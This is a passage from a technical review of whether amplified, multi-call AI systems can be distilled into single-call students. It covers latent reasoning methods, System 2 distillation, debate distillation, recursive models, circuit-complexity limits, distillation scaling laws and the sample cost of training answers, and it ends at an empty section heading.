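GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for GPT-2 using written steps, and took 0.062 seconds per problem instead of 0.17. LLaMA with 1 billion parameters scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% using written steps. GPT-2's score fell to 24.5% when Shen and colleagues removed the extra loss, and to 31.7% when they instead left the final step in the teacher's written solution. They think the teacher could then copy its answer from that step, so its hidden states no longer had to reflect the reasoning.

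The single token that CODI matches gives the student little information about the teacher's reasoning. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) matches a compressed form of the whole reasoning process. It collects the teacher's hidden states over every layer and token of a written solution and finds the few directions in which those states vary most. It then trains the student's five hidden steps to have the same average and pattern of variation along those directions. Because it compares only these statistics, it doesn't need to specify which written step each hidden step stands for.

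| Model | Test | No steps | LoRi, 5 hidden steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | GSM8K | 30.9% | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3B | GSM8K | 41.7% | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| LLaMA 8B | GSM8K | 39.5% | 79.3% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA 1B | GSM8K-Hard | 7.1% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| LLaMA 3B | GSM8K-Hard | 10.5% | 21.9% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 8B | GSM8K-Hard | 9.8% | 26.1% | 34.3% |

On a third set of simple word problems, SVAMP, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% and the model that wrote its steps scored 81.0%. The students were five to seven times as fast as models that wrote their steps.

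These figures need independent confirmation. Solgi and colleagues report that the student starts from the base model and makes a single pass through 128 problems. The 1-billion-parameter base model scores 4.9% on GSM8K when it answers directly, so training on those 128 problems would have to raise its score by 50 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's 2.7-point lead over written reasoning is also weak evidence of an advantage, because two groups that train the same model to write its steps can easily differ by that much. With the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, Shen and colleagues got 61.6% and Solgi and colleagues got 58.4%.

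### Where the gap closes

Written reasoning raises a model's score, and a trained student keeps part of that gain. The share it keeps is (student − no steps) / (written steps − no steps), which can be used to compare methods that started from different models. The last column of this table counts the sequential hidden steps the student takes before it answers.

| Method | Model | Test | Share of the gain kept | Hidden steps |
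|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 61% | 0 |
| Deng and colleagues | Phi-3 3.8B | GSM8K | 7% | 0 |
| Deng and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 43% | 0 |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 67% | 6 |
| CODI | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 98% | 6 |
| CODI | LLaMA 1B | GSM8K | 80% | 6 |
| LoRi | LLaMA 8B | GSM8K | 107% | 5 |
| LoRi | LLaMA 3B | GSM8K-Hard | 52% | 5 |
| LoRi | LLaMA 8B | GSM8K-Hard | 67% | 5 |

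Only Deng's student models answer without any recurrent steps, and on word problems they lose between a third and nearly all of the gain from written reasoning. The methods that come close to written reasoning on GSM8K all run the network several more times in sequence. They are faster than a model that writes out its steps, but they use more sequential computation than a single pass allows.

GSM8K-Hard is mostly GSM8K with larger numbers. The reasoning steps are the same, so the remaining gap probably comes from arithmetic. A model that writes out a seven-digit product uses one forward pass for every digit or two, and it can read the result back exactly. If the step is hidden, the model has to compute the whole number at once and store it precisely enough for the next step to use.

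More hidden steps don't seem to fix this. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at six steps, and Solgi and colleagues found no gain beyond five. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that running all the planned steps can lower accuracy, because the later ones mostly rearrange candidate answers and can weaken the right one. Stopping at a suitable point for each question raised accuracy by up to 7.2 points.

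On some subjects, a model may do just as well without writing out its reasoning. When Solgi and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA both with and without written reasoning, direct answers scored higher on coding (41.2% against 32.5%), science questions (91.1% against 86.3%) and commonsense questions (90.7% against 74.3%). This may be because small models write poor reasoning, so a larger model could still benefit from writing out its steps on the same questions.

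All of these experiments compress short solutions. CODI learned to replace written reasoning about 25 tokens long, or about 65 when it included ordinary sentences. Studies reviewed in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that CODI recovers the intermediate results of multi-hop questions but takes shortcuts on longer chains, and that hidden reasoning collapses on deeper tasks. The training methods in the table used problems that state all the numbers needed, so their success is weak evidence about whether the same training would let a model combine two facts from memory.

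## Training one call to reproduce the result of many

The slow models in the last section each wrote out their steps in a single call, whereas an amplified system makes several separate calls and combines the results. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of whether one call can learn to reproduce the combined result. In its terms, borrowed from psychology, a System 1 model answers directly, and a System 2 method first writes intermediate text, in one call or several. The teacher and student were both Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Current models score far higher, but the set-up is close to one round of amplification, with a fixed program in place of H.

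### Four teachers

The four slow methods that Yu and colleagues tried to compress were:

- Chain of thought, in a single call.
- Rephrase and respond. One call restates the question in more detail, and another answers the restated version.
- System 2 attention. As *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes it, one call rewrites the prompt without the parts that would harm the answer, and another answers from the rewritten prompt.
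- Branch-solve-merge. One call splits the task into parts, a separate call handles each part, and a program combines the results.

Branch-solve-merge most resembles the transit example. Yu and colleagues used it to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. In one of their training examples, a user asked why their coffee had become watery. Answer A suggested using more coffee and checking the grind, and answer B asked how the user made it. The method had three stages:

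1. Branch. The model listed criteria for a good answer: relevance, accuracy, clarity, helpfulness and personalisation.
2. Solve. It scored both answers on each criterion independently. A got 4 out of 5 every time. B got 1 for personalisation and 2 for everything else.
3. Merge. Averaging gave 4.0 for A and 1.8 for B, so A won.

All this takes five to six times as much compute as asking for a verdict the usual way. The student reads the same question and the same two answers but outputs only the verdict.

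### Filtering without the right answers

Yu and colleagues assumed nobody knew the correct answers to the training questions, as in amplification. They ran each teacher on the questions, discarded its intermediate text, and used consistency to decide which final answers to keep.

For tasks with one short answer, they ran the teacher several times and kept the most common answer, dropping the question if there was a tie. This can work well even when the teacher is usually wrong. Suppose it is right 44.5% of the time on every question and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The right answer then wins if it comes up at least twice, which happens about 93% of the time in eight attempts. For the judging task, they ran branch-solve-merge twice on each pair, with the two answers in opposite orders, and dropped the pair if the winner changed. For trivia questions, they sampled twenty answers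 and had the model write the answer that most of them supported.

None of these checks catches a mistake that the teacher makes every time. In the coffee example, answer A blames grounds that are too fine. That is backwards, since finer grounds normally make stronger coffee, but the teacher gave the answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy.

### Where the student caught up

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens written per question in brackets. For the two judging tests, accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with human judges.

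| Teacher | Task | Model without training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and respond | Join the last letters of some words | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Rephrase and respond | Track a coin through flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| System 2 attention | Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Branch-solve-merge | Judging, questions like the training set | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
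| Branch-solve-merge | Judging, MT-bench | 28.1% (4) | 64.5% (2,063) | 72.4% (4) |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K word problems | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

The distilled judge is the best result. It wrote about 1/500 as many tokens as its teacher, agreed with people more often, and changed its verdict less often when the two answers swapped places (12% of pairs against 30% on the first judging test). It kept its lead over the teacher on MT-bench, whose questions differ more from the training data. It also beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 gave its verdict directly, but GPT-4 with written reasoning stayed slightly ahead on MT-bench, at 73.8%.

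Part of the student's lead comes from the filter. The teacher in the table judges each pair once, while the student learned only from verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. A fairer comparison would run branch-solve-merge in both orders, which takes twice the computation. The splitting also mattered. Yu and colleagues trained another student on the model's own verdicts without the splitting. Averaged over the eight MT-bench categories, that student agreed with people about 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the student of branch-solve-merge.

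The control, which trained the student on the model's own filtered answers with no rephrasing call, helped on the letter-joining task but not on the coin task. It raised letter-joining accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%. Training with rephrasing reached 98.0%, so more than half of that gain was possible without it. The model could already join letters some of the time and had to learn to do it reliably. On the coin task the control scored 54.5%, slightly worse than no training, so the gain there depended on rephrasing.

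Filtering also helped directly. Without it, the letter-joining student scored 87.5% and the trivia student 78.6%.

I think the judge is better evidence about direct answers than the other students are, because four tokens leave no room for reasoning. The coin-flip student wrote 50 tokens to answer a yes-or-no question, so its output probably included some reasoning.

### The failure on word problems

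Distilling chain of thought failed on GSM8K. The student solved 7.1% of the problems, about the same as the original model when prompted with eight example questions and answers without worked steps (7.6%). Voting over ten attempts raised the student to 7.4%, while the teacher reached 59.4%.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the task, which "requires a very different kind of reasoning" from the others. They note that people also can't do some tasks without deliberate thought, and they leave open exactly when distillation works. They add that complex symbolic steps are difficult to carry out in a network's hidden states, which is consistent with the depth limit.

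Their training data probably made things worse. The vote removed only 12 of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, and just 56.8% of the answers it kept were right. Deng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a model a tenth of the size, on answers alone, and it scored 38%. The student's 7.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do when it answers directly, although Mistral also scored well below what it achieved with written reasoning.

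### Debates and teams

More recent work mostly lets the student write out its reasoning. The student still has to replace many calls with one, but the task is easier because it doesn't have to do all the computation inside its layers.

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distilled debates. Here a debate is a discussion in which copies of a model read each other's solutions and revise their own. *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes this from the better-known proposal in which two models argue against each other before a judge. In AgentArk, five agents debated for up to three rounds and another agent summed up, which makes up to 16 calls. The teachers' data went through a filter with access to the correct answers, so the student saw only solutions that ended correctly. Luo and colleagues then trained students in three ways:

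- on the agents' worked solutions;
- on up to three different correct solutions to each question;
- by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that scored each step of the student's reasoning.

On average across all students, training raised single-agent performance by 4.8%, to slightly below that of the full debate. The average gain was 4% to 6% on questions like those in training and 1% to 3% on other kinds.

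Much of that gain came from having a stronger model as teacher. The case closest to amplification uses the same model as student and debaters. Qwen3-8B scored 88.17% on GSM8K before distillation. After learning from debates among five copies of itself, it scored 87.11% with the worked solutions, 86.43% with several solutions per question and 88.42% with step-by-step rewards. The last score is a gain of 0.25 points, which is well within chance on a test of about 1,300 questions. When the debaters were copies of the larger Qwen3-32B, the step-reward student reached 89.05%. Gemma-7B, which is much weaker at arithmetic, rose from 51.1% to 66.3% after learning several solutions per question from the same 32B debaters. Perhaps five copies of Qwen3-8B in debate were hardly better than one at these problems, which would leave little to distil.

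Adding debaters didn't help much either. Going from 5 agents to 10 or 20 gave the 8-billion-parameter student smaller and smaller gains, and a 0.6-billion-parameter student none.

Luo and colleagues also replaced the debate with AgentVerse, in which a team of agents works together. With 32B teachers, the best student gained 0.36 points on GSM8K. *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses a shorter debate between two teachers. Each answers a coding or tool-use request alone, then sees both answers and revises its own. This takes four calls in total.

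One model can also replace a team of agents without further training. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns each agent's role into a skill with a short description and instructions. One model then picks the skill it needs where the team would have passed the work to another agent. This removes only the separate calls, and the model still writes out its reasoning.

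Replacing a team of calls with a single call may lose little performance, because some of the team's advantage comes from writing more. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that a single agent does better when both have the same budget of thinking tokens. If this is generally true, a student starts with most of what its teacher had if it is allowed to write at length, but not if it answers directly.

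### Tree search and recursive models

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, distinguishes search that a model runs while answering from search that developers use to produce training data. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses search to produce training data. It builds a tree that starts from the question, and each branch adds one reasoning step. Every path from the question to an end point is a complete solution attempt, and the model is trained on paths from the tree. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly distils a search over written thoughts into ordinary written reasoning.

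A student of this kind learns to write one good path. It doesn't explore the alternatives, but it still takes every step on the path in sequence. The searchless chess networks didn't have the help of these intermediate steps, since they had to pick a move without writing any of the lines the search had followed.

Recursive language models come closest to the tree of calls in iterated amplification. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects parts of the prompt and calls the model on them as many times as necessary, instead of reading the prompt directly. On OOLONG-Pairs, a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 in a single call, 58.0 with one level of calls below it, 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three.

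More levels don't always make a better teacher. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that a second level made the models start redundant calls, take far longer and depart from the required format.

Nobody appears to have trained a model to give a recursive model's answers in a single call. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a much larger model working recursively. Its median improvement across four kinds of task was 28%, even though the training tasks came from unrelated areas. But the trained model still works recursively, and it learned how to split a problem, which carries over to new questions more easily than a set of final answers would.

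A single-call student can't do some recursive tasks because their input is too long. One of the tests supplies 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, while GPT-5 can accept only 272,000 at once. OOLONG-Pairs would be a better test of distillation, since its 32,000 tokens fit easily.

A student that writes its reasoning could also record the whole tree in one long text, but it would still differ from a recursive model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that each call in a recursive model returns only its answer, so the call above never reads the scratch work. A single chain of thought keeps all the scratch work in context, so the student has to ignore most of what it has written.

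### What the extra calls contribute

The calls in these systems do three jobs. They can gather more considerations, as when branch-solve-merge scores five criteria. They can reduce random error, as in a vote. Or they can work through a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. The table sorts the cases by the calls' main job and counts the calls needed for one answer, excluding repeats used for filtering.

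| Main job of the calls | Teacher and task | Calls | Does the student write its reasoning? | Student compared with teacher | Are test questions like training questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather considerations | Branch-solve-merge, judging | About 6 | No | 9 points ahead; 8 on MT-bench | Yes; less so on MT-bench |
| Reduce random error | Debate, Luo and colleagues | Up to 16 | Yes | Slightly behind on average | Both kinds tested |
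| Short chain | Rephrase and respond, letters | 2 | Possibly | 54 points ahead | Yes |
| Short chain | Rephrase and respond, coins | 2 | Possibly | 1.5 points behind | Yes |
| Short chain | System 2 attention, trivia | 2 | Possibly | 5 points ahead | Yes |
| Longer chain | Chain of thought, GSM8K | 1, or 10 with a vote | No | 46 points behind, or 52 | Yes |

Some of these labels could be disputed. A debate has up to three dependent rounds, but its agents are copies of one model with the same information, so they can do little for each other beyond catching slips. A tree search does all three jobs.

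Extra calls that reduce random error should be the easiest to compress into one. Suppose the teacher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are random. A majority vote of nine such answers is right about 73% of the time. A student trained on many of the teacher's single answers learns to give the right answer about 60% probability, so if it always outputs the more probable answer, it is right every time. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves a related result for models that write their reasoning. A group of models votes to label new questions of the same kind as in training, and one model is trained on those labels. The single model's error guarantee improves with more data at the same rate as the group's.

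However, this gain probably runs out quickly. Once a model reliably gives its most common answer, another round of voting will correct little. If that answer is wrong, as it was for 43% of Yu's GSM8K training answers, distillation makes the mistake permanent. To keep improving, an amplification loop needs calls that do one of the other two jobs.

Gathering considerations should also compress fairly well if the considerations are in the prompt. A network can assess several criteria in the same layers at once, and averaging them takes little depth. It would be harder if each consideration depended on a fact from memory, because current models are bad at combining two recalled facts. Long chains should compress worst, because the student has to find a shorter procedure or run out of layers.

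No study has tested this ranking, and the evidence from Yu and colleagues supports it only loosely, because their tasks differ in more than what the calls do. The letter task had 200 training questions and the coin task had 20,000, and the training answers for GSM8K had far more errors than the vote could fix. A proper test would give one model six calls arranged in three ways, as a vote, as separate criteria and as a sequence, on tasks where all three teachers are equally accurate. It would then train three students to answer directly, each on the same number of examples, and compare the gap between each student and its teacher.

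## Model size and computation per answer

A model's size limits how much it can store, and the computation behind an answer limits how much it can work out from what it has stored. Discussions of distillation often call both limits "capacity". Calling a model many times adds computation but no storage. Yu and colleagues used distillation to train a judge with 70 billion parameters, the same number as its teacher. It could store as much knowledge as the teacher, but it wrote 4 tokens per verdict, while the teacher wrote about 2,000.

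The number of facts a model can store and the computation it uses per token both grow with its number of parameters, N. Earlier researchers found that transformers can memorise up to about 2 bits of facts per parameter, and Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured about 1.6. The usual estimate for computation is 2N arithmetic operations per token, which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, refine for small models. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits of facts, or 2 gigabytes, and it uses about 16 billion operations per token. If an amplified system makes ten calls to this model and each call processes 1,000 tokens, one answer uses 160 trillion operations, but the system can still hold only 2 gigabytes of facts. A student of the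 same size that answers in a single 1,000-token call has the same capacity and uses a tenth of the computation.

### What the student has to store

In ordinary compression, the teacher is larger than the student. A 70-billion-parameter teacher can store ten times as many facts as a 7-billion-parameter student, and no training method can fit them all into the student. A student of an amplified system mostly avoids this problem, because every call in the tree goes to a copy of the same model. Ten copies of A[n] store the same facts as one copy, and if the developers start A[n+1] from A[n]'s weights, it starts with those facts too.

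The tree adds some new knowledge. H contributes judgments, such as which risks are acceptable in a transit system, but these take little room. Ten thousand answers of 100 words each are about 50 million bits of plain text, or 0.3% of what the 8-billion-parameter model can hold. Retrieved documents are a bigger problem if they change from question to question, because then the student can't learn them in advance and needs them in its prompt.

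The student also has to store shortcuts to results that the teacher works out afresh each time. Johnston and colleagues counted what this costs, using invented people who each have 17 randomly chosen relations to others, such as a mother, a boss and a best friend. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", an amplified system looks up Bob's mother in one call and her boss in another, and both calls use the same stored facts. With |N| people and |R| relations, those facts take |N||R| log₂|N| bits. A model that answers directly has two other options:

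- It can store the facts twice, once in its earlier layers and again in its later ones. By the time it has found Bob's mother, the layers that hold the first copy have already run.
- It can memorise the answer to every two-step question separately, which takes |N||R|² log₂|N| bits.

The next table gives the number of parameters each option needs for 1,000 people, at 2 bits per parameter. The last column gives the number needed for questions with five steps.

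| How the model answers | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, or written steps | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| One copy of the facts for each step | 170,000 | 420,000 |
| A memorised answer to every question | 1.4 million | 7.1 billion |

Johnston and colleagues then trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions like these. The models' size and accuracy fitted the two-copy count best when the models answered directly, and a single copy when they wrote out the first step. Their answers to new questions also fitted the two-copy account, according to which a model can use a fact as the second step only if the fact was used that way in training. Some very small models got stuck memorising separate answers, although they would have scored better by combining facts.

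Johnston and colleagues don't consider this conclusive. Their estimate depends on the figure of 2 bits per parameter, and when they searched the models' hidden states for the intermediate person, they didn't find one. If they are right, a student can need more storage than its teacher without learning any new facts. This would also help explain why the models in the *ImplicitHop* tests had learned each fact but couldn't combine them. A student can save storage by keeping only the shortcuts that people will ask for, but then the developers have to predict which ones.

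### More computation from the same weights

Looping a model's layers adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared models that ran their layers once with models of the same size that ran them four times. Both stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter, but the looped models were more accurate on Mano, a synthetic test of modular arithmetic.

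*CHASE* (2026) reports much larger gains on Mano for looped versions of Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. At the hardest level, each model scored as follows when it ran its layers once and when it repeated them until it had done 24 layers' worth of work:

| Distinct layers | Run once | Repeated to 24 layers | Number of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
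| 4 | 7.50% | 99.35% | 6 |
| 6 | 8.00% | 59.85% | 4 |
| 12 | 22.70% | 38.40% | 2 |

The three looped models did about the same amount of computation per layer pass, and the one with the fewest distinct layers was by far the best. The small models could evidently store the rules of modular arithmetic but lacked the computation to apply them often enough. Reusing the same weights at every step may also have pushed training towards a general rule. Combining recalled facts is harder, since Zhang and Chen's looped models could do it only after a further change to their design.

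### The circuit hierarchy theorem

There is a proof that extra computation sometimes can't be compressed away, whatever the weights. It concerns circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that take n bits and answer yes or no. Let C(f) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes a function f. The *circuit hierarchy theorem*, as Jukna (2014), in *On the "circuit hierarchy" theorem*, states it, is that for every t from n to 2ⁿ/4n there is a function f with

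t < C(f) ≤ 4t

So whatever size of circuit one picks, a circuit four times larger can compute something that no circuit of the original size can. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan found a simple argument that shrinks the difference from a factor of four to just n gates:

1. Some functions are extremely hard. Arora and Barak (2007), in a draft of *Computational Complexity*, count at most s³ˢ circuits of size s, which for small s is far fewer than the number of possible functions. One can therefore pick a function g that needs more than 2ⁿ/2n gates.
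2. List the inputs for which g answers yes. Let gᵢ be the function that answers yes only to the first i inputs on the list.
3. The function g₀ always answers no and needs no gates. Adding one more input to the accepted list costs at most n gates.
4. The last function on the list is g itself, which needs more than t gates for any t up to 2ⁿ/2n. Somewhere along the list the count must pass t, and the first function to pass it needs at most t + n.

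Once the weights and the length of the question are fixed, one forward pass is a circuit of some size t. For questions of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the theorem covers every t up to about 6 × 10²⁷. The 8-billion-parameter model uses perhaps 10¹⁵ gates to process a question this short, well within that range. A slightly larger circuit can therefore compute some functions that the student can't compute with any weights, so no training method can compress every larger system into a smaller one without loss.

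This has very little bearing on the questions people ask. Trevisan's function f differs in a single input from the function before it on the list, which fits in t gates, so a student of that size could match f on all but one of 2¹⁰⁰ questions. Most functions are much harder to approximate, however. Extending Arora and Barak's count shows that for nearly every function, any circuit of 2ⁿ/10n gates gets at least 18% of the inputs wrong. But nearly every function is an arbitrary list of yeses and noes with no pattern, unlike a comparison of two transit designs.

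The theorem also fits amplification imperfectly. A larger circuit can compute more functions because its extra gates can store more of an arbitrary list. An amplified system makes more calls to the same weights, so it gains computation but no room for the list, unless it can look the list up in a document. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that there is a function the amplified system can compute and a student of the same size can't. Such functions probably exist, but finding candidates takes other arguments, such as those about the number of layers.

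For specific problems, theorists can prove almost nothing of this kind. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, note that the best lower bounds for explicitly defined functions are still only linear in the length of the input. A network that does billions of operations on a short question far exceeds any such bound. Nobody can currently prove that a natural question the amplified system answers in ten calls needs more computation than one call provides, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

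### Compression experiments and a scaling law

The early experiments used small classifiers. Ba and Caruana (2014) trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones and reached accuracies that only deep networks had achieved before. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) compressed the predictions of a group of networks into one network, which is a little like compressing several model calls into one. Urban and colleagues (2017) found that in image recognition the student could be shallower than its teacher but still needed several convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. These experiments are too old and too small in scale to provide much evidence about current language models.

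Busbridge and colleagues ran a far larger study. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on ordinary English web text, with up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers measured each model by its *cross-entropy*, L, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Their formula for the student's loss is

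L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it learned from. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training on the text without a teacher. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results.

The last bracket is the most relevant. It is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the student gets bigger and one that shrinks as it is trained on more data, so no amount of data can remove the part that comes from size. The middle bracket compares the teacher's ability with the student's and changes how much a better teacher helps.

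The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit. But it can't show whether a large enough student would match its teacher, because Busbridge and colleagues chose a form in which the gap goes to zero as size and data grow without limit. They reasoned that an infinitely capable student could model any teacher.

Their experiments support three other findings:

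- The teacher's size and training history matter only through its loss. Two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students.
- Each student has a best teacher. Past that point, a better teacher produces a worse student. The student's KL divergence from the teacher grew in every case as the teacher improved.
- With enough data, a student that trains directly on the text always catches up with a distilled one and usually overtakes it. Distillation gets a small model to a given level with less training, but it doesn't lift the ceiling that its size imposes.

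The third finding applies only partly to amplification. Developers who use amplification can't train directly on correct answers, because nobody has them. The ceiling probably still applies, because it depends on the student and not on the source of its training data.

The larger difference is that every teacher in the study was a single model that ran once per token. The formula has no variable for the number of calls, so applying it to a tree of calls would mean treating the tree as another teacher with a low loss. Nobody has tested whether that is right. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that these laws describe pretraining on existing text, which differs from learning to solve problems.

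### Teachers too strong for their students

Researchers call the loss from an overly strong teacher the *capacity gap*. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) traces reports of it back through Cho and Hariharan (2019) to 2016, and lists differences in reasoning style and size among its causes. It also questions how much the gap matters in practice, because the usual tests may not reflect how people deploy these models. The gap could be a serious problem for amplification, which aims to make the teacher much better than the student.

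Some of the loss comes from the training method. *SOD* (2026) reports that under *on-policy distillation*, where the teacher rates text that the student has written, a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion one. When the researchers gave less weight to the steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the student did better with the larger teacher. The student's size hadn't changed, so its size alone can't explain the first result.

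The student model's size still matters. *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of models that recommend content to users, found that distillation improved students of every size, but smaller students gained a smaller share of the teacher's advantage.

The most detailed measurements for reasoning come from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They made five teachers by training Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems. Each teacher then taught an untrained student of every size, giving 25 pairs. The students wrote out their solutions, so these results don't apply to direct answers.

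The smallest student did worse with larger teachers, scoring 40.8% with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the 14-billion one. Larger students benefited from larger teachers. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. Every student that was larger than its teacher outscored it. When the two were the same size, as is usual in amplification, the student came within half a point of the score that reinforcement learning had achieved directly.

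Bao and colleagues summarise the students' best scores with a formula for the share of problems that the student still gets wrong:

1 − G_S = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

G_S and G_T are the student's and teacher's scores, and N_S and N_T are their sizes in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the student's size for both. When the researchers left out all the models of one size and predicted their scores from the rest, the typical error was 1.7 points. Each pair had only one training run, so the exponents are approximate.

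When the student and teacher are the same size, the formula's two size terms nearly cancel, so it predicts a student error close to the teacher's. The teachers in the study did the same amount of computation per token as a student of their size, so the data don't show what happens when the teacher does much more, as an amplified system does. If ten calls raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 80% to 90%, the formula would predict a student at almost 90%. It would predict the same result if the teacher had used ten thousand calls, and this can't hold however large the teacher's computation gets.

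### The price of a larger student

If a student of the original size does not match the amplified system, the developers can train a larger one. In Bao's formula, a student needs ten times as many parameters to halve its errors, provided the teacher stays the same and is no larger than the student. The larger student does about ten times as much computation on each token.

Whether a larger student still uses less computation than the amplified system depends on how many tokens each one processes. If each of the six calls made by the teacher of Yu's judge read 1,000 tokens, the calls processed about 8,100 tokens in total, including the 2,118 they wrote, while the student processed about 1,000. The student could then be about eight times larger before it used as much computation as its teacher. A student ten times larger would use more computation than the six calls, although it would probably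 still answer sooner because it writes far fewer tokens.

Chess gives a less encouraging estimate. The 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was 412 rating points behind Stockfish, and the last doubling in size had added 40 points. If every further doubling also added 40, closing the gap would take about ten doublings, or a network of over 300 billion parameters using more than a thousand times the computation per move. The gains had been shrinking, so the network would probably need to be even larger.

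Adding parameters is a particularly inefficient way to get more dependent steps. Parameter count grows roughly as the number of layers times the square of the width, so if developers increase both in proportion, a model with eight times as many parameters has only twice as many layers. Running the original model's layers twice in sequence gives the same number of layer passes for twice the original computation and no extra storage.

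In the amplification loop, the extra computation from larger models also compounds. Suppose each new student has to be three times as large as the last to keep up with H's three assistants. If the first model had 1 billion parameters, the tenth would have about 20 trillion, and each of H's calls to it would take nearly 20,000 times as much computation as a call to the first. The advocates' first claim, that the distilled model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, would no longer hold. If the developers keep the size fixed instead, the computation per token stays the same, and each round can improve the student only by making better use of the same number of weights and operations.

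## How many of the teacher's answers the student needs

A student of any size also needs enough training answers. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a chosen accuracy. More exactly, it is the smallest n for which a learner trained on n random examples has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest estimate counts the functions that the student could become. If Π is the set of those functions and the teacher is one of them, the standard bound, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state for imitation, is

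error ≲ log(|Π|/δ) / n

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Halving the error therefore takes twice as many examples. For a student with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, log |Π| is about 89 billion, so an error of 1% would take about 9 trillion examples. Real models need far fewer, because they start from pretrained weights and training favours some functions over others. Yu and colleagues' letter-joining student had 70 billion parameters and only 200 training questions. The useful numbers come from experiments.

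### What each answer costs

Each training answer takes one call when the teacher is a single model, but it can take a tree of calls when the teacher is an amplified system. If every question splits into five subquestions and the splitting goes three levels deep, one answer takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls, counting one call for each coordinator. A million training answers then take 156 million calls.

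One-level amplification is much cheaper. Each answer takes 1 + 5 = 6 calls, and three rounds reach the same depth. With a million answers in each round, the total is 18 million calls. For b subquestions and d levels, the calls per training question are

- (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) for the full tree
- d(b + 1) for one level per round, over all the rounds

At ten levels, this is 12.2 million calls compared with 60. The reduction is possible because each new student does the work of everything below it in the tree.

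If H is a person, H's time may cost more than the model calls. Three rounds of a million answers require three million splits. At five minutes each, that is 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. This limits how long H can spend on each question. In the critique MIRI published, Yudkowsky gives this as the reason the people in Christiano's scheme work for only a day. If each person had to work for a month, the developers couldn't collect enough examples.

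### Learning to split and learning to answer

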